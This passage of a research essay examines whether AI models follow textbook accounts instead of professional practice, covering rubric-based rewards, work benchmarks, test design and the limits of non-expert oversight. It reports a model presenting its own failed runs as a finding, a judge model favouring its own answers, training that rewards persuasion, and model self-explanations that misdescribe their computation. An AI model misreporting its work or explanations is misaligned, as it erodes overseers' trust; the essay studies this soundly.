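Taylor's managers could watch factory workers without their consent, but training a model on professional judgement requires the professionals' cooperation. Workers who distrust their employer could hand over the official procedure and keep the rest to themselves, as the copier technician did with his private sheet of tips. The resulting record would look like actual practice but be closer to the manual.

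### How a rubric becomes a training signal

Professionals can also supply a rubric. The model then writes its own answers and learns from how well they meet the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions this way:

1. For each question, a person or a strong model writes a list of criteria, typically 7 to 20, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
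2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A model judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program turns these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

5. The training algorithm compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely.

Here is an invented rubric for replying to the child who thought that 15 − 6 was 11, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used. The third reply, also invented, praises the child's effort, explains that 11 is too high and suggests counting down six from 15, but doesn't give the answer.

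| Criterion | Weight | Expert's reply | Novice's reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear that 11 is wrong (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows a way to check (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Encourages the child (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids giving the answer (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 | 1.2/2.9 = 0.41 | 2.9/2.9 = 1 |

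The average reward is 0.70. If a model had written these three replies, training would make the third more likely, the novice's less likely and the expert's very slightly less likely. The third reply may well be the best one for most children. But if this child needed to see the method worked through once, the expert was right to give the answer, even though the rubric penalises it.

A rubric can include an exception only if its writer thinks of it. An expert writing a rubric is putting practice into words again, and is likely to leave things out, as the surgeons did when they taught. The expert's categories may not help either, since forcing GPT-4o's account of tutoring into the experts' three steps made it less useful. Training on rubrics may therefore improve a model's textbook knowledge without teaching it the practice.

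A rubric for a single question can still be much more specific than a textbook. Gunjal and colleagues found that one list of general criteria for every question worked worse than a separate list for each. Rubrics can also cover method. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is correct.

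It is less clear whether experts need to write the rubrics themselves. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a model and tested the resulting models on 1,000 medical conversations held out of training.

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
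| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics that a model had derived from good answers, so the answers may have contained most of what the physicians would have written down. The test itself used physicians' rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics over models trained to imitate, so the low score for imitation is weaker evidence against training on recorded work than it appears. On a separate multiple-choice science test, which avoids this problem, training on rubrics improved scores by at most 7% over training on a judge's overall score.

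### Rubric scores and overall judgement

In the experiments in this table, the judge read the rubric but gave each answer one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this generally worked better than adding up the weights. Rubrics also helped model judges of every size prefer a practitioner-approved answer to an altered version of it. This is probably easier than telling an expert's answer from a competent textbook one.

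Experts judging a whole piece of work often disagree with its rubric score. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for judging freelance projects but dropped them because work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Artificial Analysis addressed a similar problem in a test of legal work, the current version of which gives no credit to a document that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication.

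Partial scores can also mislead. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the limit on answer length set so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

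The models did worst on tasks like these, which require judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Newer models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

A test can avoid misleading partial scores by giving credit only for answers that meet every criterion. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, is scored this way, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%. But this scoring method can't account for standards that are missing from the rubric.

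Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives both kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks. The Elo rating is based on direct comparisons of two models' work, and a higher rating means a model wins more often.

| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
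| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

The three models in the middle are almost tied on the rubric, but in direct comparisons, an Elo gap of 189 points means Opus 5.5 should beat Gemini 4 Carbon about three times out of four. The comparisons evidently reflected something the rubric missed, which may have been professional quality or just attractive presentation. Anthropic doesn't say whether experts made the comparisons.

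### Adjusting models to physicians' views

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, tried to bring models closer to experts by changing the prompts instead of the training. They gave three models and five physicians 44 invented cases about patients' right to decide on their own care, each with a yes-or-no question. They measured agreement with kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

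κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The physicians agreed well with one another (0.77), as did the models (0.73), but the models barely agreed with the physicians' majority view until the researchers adjusted the prompts.

| Model | Cases agreed, before | κ before | Cases agreed, after | κ after |
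|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |

The researchers reworded questions, added examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning until they could not reduce the disagreements any further. They measured the improvement on the same 44 cases and report no test on new ones. The final figures therefore show how closely prompts can fit known answers, but not how well the models would agree with physicians on other cases.

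Some of the rewording also gave the answer away. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in the girl's interest. It answered no when the revised question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", because a guardian had to consent.

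Gemini evidently had access to the rule but failed to apply it. The rule is standard textbook material, so Gemini's first answer differed from the textbook as well as from the physicians. The study shows that models can agree with one another and still disagree with experts, as they did when they rated maths lessons, but it is weak evidence that their answers favour textbook accounts over practice.

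### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals on the kind of work the professionals do. The people who supplied the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and a typical task took them about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and ranked unlabelled work from a professional and from models. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style.

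In 2025, the graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, the highest rate for any model. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%. Experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons; many comparisons were therefore close.

More recent standings don't include professionals. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' version with an Elo rating of 1866, and two other models were within the margin of error. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so it ranks models against each other without showing how far they are from the experts.

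GDPval also excludes tasks that require a lot of tacit knowledge or involve communicating with other people. Its requests spell out context that a professional would normally have to work out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

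Some gains on GDPval have little to do with expertise. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and prompting it to check its files carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

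The best agent had a success rate of 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and by November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 successes to 99.

This is better evidence about unwritten standards than a rubric score would be, because the evaluators judged the work as a whole. An agent that succeeds on a design project has probably met some standards that nobody wrote down. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models must fail wherever standards are unwritten.

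The results don't show that training on professionals' work caused the improvement. Many of the early failures were crude, with 35.7% of the products incomplete and 17.6% containing corrupted files, so agents could improve a great deal just by finishing the work. They also got better equipment, and by July the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. To measure the effect of training on professionals' work, we would need to compare the same model with and without it, and developers don't seem to have published such a comparison.

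An acceptable product may also have been made in a way that no expert would choose. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen, which nobody could have seen from the picture alone. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were still unprofessional.

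A client may have no reason to care how a designer made a logo. The method matters more when someone has to build from the work or change it later, as software maintainers do. The index provides little evidence about how well work holds up in such cases, because evaluators in the original study spent an average of 11 minutes on each project and nobody used the products afterwards. It also excludes work that requires talking to the client, which is how many professionals find out what the client needs.

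## How to test whether a model gives the textbook answer

Testing whether a model chooses what a professional would choose requires situations where the textbook and skilled practitioners give different answers. If they agree, we can't tell from the model's answer which one it followed. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this, because its evaluators judged whether a client would accept an agent's work.

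The researcher should write down both the textbook answer and the practitioner's answer before giving any model the question. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a bad answer came from a textbook. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) did something similar for 223 professional tasks, recording the expert's reading of each situation and the mistakes a model would probably make. In one task, the model had to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour had driven colleagues to quit. The files mentioned, without comment, that he had sued a former employer and was the only person in charge of three important systems. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan, the kind that sets goals such as taking part in code reviews. The expert answer treats the plan as possible evidence in a lawsuit, so it sets only goals the engineer can meet alone, because otherwise he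 could blame his colleagues for not cooperating.

KWBench is a weaker test of practice than it may seem. Maloo matched each situation to a pattern from game theory, so the expert answer comes partly from a textbook theory. He then asked practitioners whether the scenario and the reasoning were realistic, but none of them took the test, so we don't know how many would have given the expert answer.

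Maloo's edits to the wording are worth copying. Some early files revealed the answer, such as a contract review that called certain terms "Surprisingly loose". Maloo replaced these comments with the raw terms and rewrote any line that stood out from the text around it.

The test should also include some items on which the textbook and practitioners agree. These don't count towards the score, but they show whether a prompt makes the model reject the textbook answer even when practitioners agree with it.

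### Finding out what practitioners do

Asking practitioners how they usually work isn't enough, because their descriptions may be as inaccurate as those of Argyris's management consultant. Watching them is more direct, but the relevant situations may be rare, and an observer often can't tell why someone did something.

Records cover more cases. The Korean cancer registry shows which treatments thousands of patients received. *Edustories* (2026), a collection of real classroom cases, describes each situation and the teacher's intervention, and labels how successful the intervention was. But records often leave out what the practitioner noticed.

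Thinking aloud can fill part of this gap. Practitioners say whatever comes to mind as they work, which *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* describes as possibly more accurate than asking them later. But it can slow urgent decisions and interfere with the thinking itself. Invented cases avoid these problems, but people may treat a real patient differently from how they say they would treat an imaginary one. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, a researcher observed trainee doctors, recorded them thinking aloud with real patients, and then used the transcripts to interview them about their reasons.

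The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis for difficult cases. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 during a project with commanders at fires. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, present it as an extension of an older technique for discussing critical incidents, with added questions about the cues and judgements behind each decision. It was the most common technique in a systematic review, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*. Cibulski, Dimara and colleagues, in *Supporting Domain Characterization in Visualization Design Studies With the Critical Decision Method*, describe five steps:

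1. The interviewers choose a real incident that challenged the practitioner, and in which a novice would probably have acted differently.
2. The practitioner tells the whole story with little interruption.
3. The interviewers build a timeline and retell it, so that the practitioner can correct mistakes and fill gaps.
4. They mark the decision points, where the practitioner could have understood the situation differently or taken another course.
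5. They ask about each decision point, including what the practitioner saw or heard, what they were trying to achieve, which other options they had and how they chose.

The interview takes about two hours. Cibulski and colleagues used the method with engineers, one of whom was redesigning a water turbine. She took a sharp curve in the line showing pressure along the blade as a cue to change the blade's shape. She might not have mentioned this if asked a general question about how to design turbines.

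They discarded one interview after discovering, once it had begun, that the participant had relied on a routine procedure and had too little experience. They skipped the retelling of the timeline and later regretted losing the chance to check their version. Two interviewers largely agreed on where the decisions lay, but wrote them up in very different formats and levels of detail. Wong (2003) notes in *Critical Decision Method data analysis* that the two main publications on the method contain little on how to analyse the interviews.

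A more basic problem is that the method still depends on what practitioners remember and can put into words. Even with cognitive task analysis, surgeons describing an emergency operation left out many steps. The method is therefore best for finding situations where practitioners depart from the manual, and the cues that lead them to do so. The researcher can then check records or observe other practitioners to see whether they do the same. If neither is possible, a new group of practitioners can work through the cases without knowing what the study is about.

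### A simple measure

For the items on which the model gives one of the two answers, the researcher can calculate

textbook share = textbook answers / (textbook answers + practitioners' answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 items. It gives the textbook answer to 54, the practitioners' answer to 18 and some other answer to 28. Excluding the other answers, its textbook share is 54/72, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The researcher should also report the 28 other answers, because some of them may be ordinary mistakes.

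The model's 75% textbook share means little without a comparison, so practitioners who did not help set the standard should take the test too. If their share is 30%, the model departs a great deal from practice, but if it is 70%, the model may not differ from them at all.

The share also doesn't show who is right. Suppose an outcome measure later shows which answer was better for each of the 72 items. The table gives two invented sets of results, A and B.

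| Model's answer | Items | A: textbook better | A: practitioners better | B: textbook better | B: practitioners better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 54 | 42 | 12 | 10 | 44 |
| Practitioners' | 18 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 14 |

In A, the model chose the better answer for 56 items (78%). Always following the textbook would have been right for 46 (64%), and always following the practitioners for 26 (36%). In B, the model was right for 24 items (33%), while always following the practitioners would have been right for 58 (81%). The textbook share is 75% in both, but it is a reason to bring the model closer to practice only in B.

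Real outcomes are harder to get, because a record shows only what happened after the action someone took. To learn what would have happened if they had followed the other answer, the researcher needs similar cases in which someone did. The liver cancer patients whom Yang and colleagues compared were not similar enough. A randomised trial would solve this problem where it is ethical to run one.

### Telling missing knowledge from unused knowledge

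If the textbook share is high, the model may lack the practitioners' answer or may just not give it by default. To find out which, the researcher can ask each question in four ways, starting a new conversation each time and keeping whatever the previous version added:

1. Ask the question plainly.
2. Ask what experienced people really do in this situation.
3. Add the context they would have, such as how frail the patient is.
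4. Add examples of what practitioners did in other situations.

| Version at which the textbook share first becomes low | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Plain question | The model follows practice by default |
| What experienced people do | It has the knowledge but gives the recommended answer by default |
| Context | The plain question left out something the answer depends on |
| Examples | The examples either taught the model the practice or reminded it |
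| None | The model lacks the knowledge, or these prompts can't bring it out |

If a model gives the textbook answer only when context is missing, practitioners should answer the question without that context too. If they also give the textbook answer, the question was at fault, but if they correctly guess the missing context, the model lacks part of their skill.

It is harder to tell whether examples taught the model something new or brought out knowledge it already had. If a few examples from quite different situations work as well as many similar ones, the model probably already had the knowledge. The researcher also needs to check that the examples help because of their content. Cho and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-4o's account of expert maths tutoring, replacing it with advice for writing tutors, either unchanged or with mathematical terms swapped in. All four versions lowered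 scores, by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of ten.

A model that never gives the practitioners' answer may still know it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when shown the passage that originally preceded each one. But without reasoning first, these models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked in several ways. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong one. Researchers should therefore let the model reason, and also ask it to choose between the textbook answer and the practitioners' answer, before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.

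*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. So asking a model what experienced people really do can also fail because it may describe what they should do instead.

The opposite risk is that a prompt gives away the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall by giving a model the first token of the correct answer and comparing the result with that from a wrong but equally plausible first token. A similar check is to add a detail that looks important but shouldn't change the answer. If the model changes its answer anyway, it is reacting to the hint rather than using knowledge of the work. Items on which the textbook and practitioners agree provide another check, because a model that departs from the textbook answer on these items is probably treating the obvious answer as a trap.

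Maloo concludes that models have the knowledge KWBench requires, because they can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly. But someone can define a conflict of interest without being able to handle one. Maloo acknowledges that running the same tasks with explicit hints would settle whether models have the required knowledge, but did not do this.

### How the test can mislead

A model may give the practitioners' answer because the test was in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that benchmark scores reflect both memorisation and real generalisation, and recommends using withheld questions and changing the wording. Researchers can also alter some questions so that practitioners would give the textbook answer. A model that has memorised the original answer will probably repeat it.

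Disagreement among practitioners limits how well even an expert can score on a test. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, point out that if 60% of experts choose the majority answer, another expert like them should match it only about 60% of the time. They checked this on chest X-rays by testing three radiologists against a standard set by five others. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five agreed, but only 63% where the five had split three to two.

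Disagreement among practitioners can hide a model's weakness. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 22 points below the five radiologists at spotting medical devices on the X-rays when the radiologists agreed with each other. When the radiologists disagreed, the models scored slightly above them, mostly because the radiologists scored lower themselves. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. The textbook share is most informative where nearly all practitioners give the same answer, though those items may leave out the hardest parts of the job.

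Some disagreement arises because hospitals and companies have their own habits and resources. Yang and colleagues told their models when two newer drug treatments had become available in Korea, since a model might otherwise have recommended a treatment that no doctor there could prescribe. Researchers should recruit practitioners from several places and include any local limits in the question.

A grader who scores overall quality may reward the polish of a textbook answer. On the KWBench tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, it still met about 60% of the secondary criteria for thoroughness. It is safer to ask the grader only whether a response recommends the textbook answer or the practitioner's, and to have practitioners check a sample. The researcher also needs a rule for responses that mention both answers, such as counting the one the model would act on.

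The prompt can make a model more likely to give the textbook answer, most obviously when it includes the guidelines. A question that appears to come from a patient may also get a more cautious answer than one that appears to come from a colleague. Researchers should test both wordings and give most weight to the one closer to how people will use the model.

### Comparing the standards in the six cases

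The studies of tutoring, lessons, diagnosis, liver cancer, physics and software judged models against different standards, which can detect different failures.

| Standard | Where researchers used it | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' own words | Tutoring | Departures from what experts say they do | Whatever they omit or wrongly believe about their work |
| Experts' decisions | Tutoring, liver cancer, physics | Departures from practice | The reasons, and whether the practice is good |
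| Expert panels | Diagnosis | Departures from shared judgement about the same facts | Mistakes that the panel members share |
| Outcomes | Lessons, liver cancer | Whether a model's choices go with better results | Whether practitioners would have chosen differently |
| Acceptance by the people responsible | Software | Failures to meet standards that nobody wrote down | Whether those standards matter later |

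The table leaves out the trained observers who rated maths lessons, because they applied a codified account of good teaching. If Hardy and Kim had used only the observers' ratings, they might have favoured models that were no better at ranking lessons by pupils' gains.

Comparisons with outcomes need a baseline too, because even good predictions can match a noisy measure poorly. Hardy and Kim compared the models' ratings with simple predictors of pupils' gains, such as a teacher's years of experience. METR's maintainers provided a similar baseline for software by also reviewing human-written changes.

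The full test needs outcomes, a record of practice and the four versions of each question. The record is necessary because a model can get good results without working as experts do. None of the six cases has all three parts. Yang and colleagues had treatment records and survival data, but supplied the guidelines in every prompt. Cho and colleagues compared accounts with and without examples of experts' behaviour, but relied mainly on a model judge. Tutoring may be the easiest place to run the full test, because online lessons leave a written record and a short quiz at the end can show within the hour whether pupils did better with the textbook's reply or the expert's.

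## Why overseers without the skill miss the difference

Practitioners have to supply the standard for such a test, but they can't judge every answer a model gives in training or in use. Most overseers, the people and systems that judge these answers, have never done the job themselves. Rousse and Scapini point out that many professionals now also supervise AI work they could not have produced, while remaining responsible for it. They need to be able to tell work that fits the situation from work that is "merely procedurally adequate".

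### What an overseer can check

Someone who has never done a job can still check whether an answer is clear, looks complete, cites sources and agrees with the textbook. These checks catch faults such as invented references. But a codified answer does well on all four almost automatically, because it comes from documents that people wrote to be clear and complete, and that others cite.

Technicians found the faulty part behind an E053 fault on a Xerox copier by crashing the machine until another code appeared. To a manager who has never repaired a copier, replacing the parts that the manual lists would look better on every check, and crashing the machine would look likely to damage it.

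Completeness can also mislead because part of an expert's skill is knowing what to leave out. A doctor who knows that an oestrogen cream is irrelevant to a suspected stroke may not mention it, and a lay reader can't tell whether the doctor dismissed the cream or overlooked it.

To a manager without the skill, a shortcut and a blunder look alike, so approving the textbook plan is a reasonable choice. But an organisation that relies on that approval may be less protected than it thinks. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that compulsory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking.

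### How a small preference grows in training

In one common form of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers in line with the raters' choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the result if this training works perfectly:

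new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so a large β keeps the model close to its old answers, while a small β lets it concentrate on the answers with the highest rewards.

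The formula comes from maximising the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't increase this quantity. This requires the logarithm of (new probability / old probability) to equal reward/β plus the same constant for every answer, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

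In this invented example, a model starts out favouring the practical answer, but the overseers prefer the textbook one. β is 0.25.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 30% | 1.0 | 54.6 | 16.4 | 76% |
| Practical | 70% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 24% |

Even a weak preference among overseers can have this effect. Under the model of choice that Rafailov and colleagues describe, an overseer prefers the textbook answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. So the practical answer could win 38% of the comparisons and still fall from 70% to 24% of the model's answers. The preference might come from the four checks or from typicality bias, which is a liking for familiar text.

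The result depends heavily on β. With the same rewards, the textbook answer would end at 41% if β were 1 and at 98% if β were 0.1. Real training only approximates the formula and may fall short or overshoot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β can make a model favour a few answers, because learning to repeat one acceptable answer is easier than learning the right mixture.

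The same arithmetic would help the practical answer if the overseers recognised its value. If the two rewards were swapped, the textbook answer's probability would drop to about 5%. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reward can raise a probability that starts at zero. If a model almost never produces the expert's answer, this kind of training has almost no instances of it to reward, even when the overseers are experts.

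Training a model on non-experts' verdicts also changes what it is rewarded for. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares this training to paying an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert, which rewards persuasion. Persuasive answers are often good, but persuasiveness is least reliable as a sign of quality when the non-expert can't check the answer.

### Lay raters, model judges and specialists

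Researchers can find out how much non-experts miss by giving the same answers to several kinds of rater. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.6's replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. It looked at endorsement, which mostly meant agreeing with the poster's view of what had caused a problem or who was to blame. A warm, measured reply can endorse a doubtful view of events and make it seem settled.

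Two raters with clinical training agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters noticed only 18 of these (60%), but 86% of the instances of comforting behaviour. Lay raters also found GPT-5.6's replies about equally helpful whether it was playing a friend or a therapist, even though it endorsed the writers' views more as a friend.

Two model judges agreed with the trained raters' average on endorsement more closely than the lay raters' average did (kappa of 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41). But the trained raters agreed with each other at only 0.40, so their average was not a very reliable standard. Everyone also worked from versions of the same written definitions, and the models may have done well because they are good at applying a codified account.

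Model judges did less well when specialists could use their own judgement. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, collected 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, the guideline-based medical service. In a blinded comparison, 149 American physicians judged answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to questions in their own specialties. The three general models then judged the same pairs of answers.

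The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. On Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings, Gemini averaged 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, −0.20. A jury of models averaged −0.07. These figures are rough because, with four systems, there are only six pairs to compare on each criterion.

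The physicians may have been influenced by appearances too. They spent a median of about two minutes on each submission. Every system won more often than it lost on both accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer of the two. A longer answer may well be more complete, but there is less reason to expect it to be more accurate.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer is too confident. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would point out the missing information, ask about it or express suitable doubt. Four models from different companies judged all the replies, and two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50.

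| Model judges who approved | Replies | Approved by the stricter clinician | Approved by the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 31 | 23 | 26 |
| One to three | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31 replies that all four judges had approved (about a quarter), and the more lenient one rejected 5. With so few replies, the stricter clinician's true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 43%. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (κ = 0.47), so an overseer's apparent error rate depends a good deal on which expert checks the work.

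Some of the disagreement may come from how Afrasyab cut the messages. Most cuts in the sample fell in the middle of a word, and some left a question that a model could still answer. The judges probably didn't lack medical knowledge, since the same four models scored 92% to 96% on medical exam questions. They seem to have accepted confident, finished-looking answers too readily, as we would also expect of a lay person relying on clarity and completeness.

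Other studies suggest that model judges do best when someone can fully specify what to look for. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did narrow jobs such as finding a diagnosis in a list, and a clinician judged at least 95% of what it identified to be correct. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), model judges agreed with three nutrition professionals on factual accuracy and completeness about as well as the professionals agreed with one another. The judges were much more lenient on safety, but the professionals also disagreed with one another about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94. The lower values were concentrated in open-ended counselling and complex clinical writing.

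These studies show that non-experts and model judges miss things that specialists notice. The evidence that these raters mistake good practice for error is indirect, because none of the studies gave them a textbook answer and a practitioner's answer to the same question.

### Asking the model how it worked

An overseer who can't judge an answer might ask the model how it arrived at it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two routes working in parallel, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

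Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, its explanation is a codified account in the strictest sense. Like the management consultant's account of how he handled disagreements, it gives the approved method instead of the one Claude uses. Other models also have their own ways of adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a method related to turning the hands of a clock.

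An overseer who read Claude's explanation would find nothing wrong with it, because the answer is right and every schoolchild learns the method it describes. In harder work, a model could likewise justify a choice by citing a guideline that played no part in it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces its answer and its later explanation in separate computations, and the explanation need not draw on whatever produced the answer. Reading more explanations can't show whether it did, because a model might also use information it never mentions.

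Later work is more encouraging about whether models can learn to report on themselves. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to give particular weights to the features of a choice, then asked them what the weights were. The models' reports were partly accurate, and training on examples of accurate reports made them more so, even for weights the researchers had not instilled. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so better than other models trained to explain those same workings.

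Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more doubtful. In some earlier experiments, models had seemed to recognise when researchers directly altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards an idea. Four models often mistook this for direct tampering, so they may have been detecting that something was odd without knowing what had happened inside them. In another type of experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, which suggests that the models had not needed inside knowledge.

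*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a method that may help overseers even if this dispute continues. It adds an "observer" role to a model to answer questions about what the model did. The researchers trained the observer on answers derived from the model's actual behaviour, then tested whether it could detect problems such as lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Its average score was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the model directly. The score is the chance that a method rates a random case of misbehaviour above a random innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the model's internal workings helped the observer.

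None of these tests measured whether a model had followed a textbook where a practitioner would not. Even with a model's accurate report that it had followed the textbook, an overseer without the skill would still not know whether doing so was a mistake.

### Whether AI help can replace the skill

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, proposed a way to test this, now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get good answers from the model without help from experts, and the researchers then compare the results with the experts' answers. If the non-experts can match the experts on tasks like these, similar methods might work later, when models know more than any available expert.

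*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early version of this experiment. People answered exam questions, and questions about passages they had little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable model. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had more than one exchange with the model. People may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone learning to spot a wrong answer, and it becomes less useful as models' knowledge surpasses that of the people they assist.

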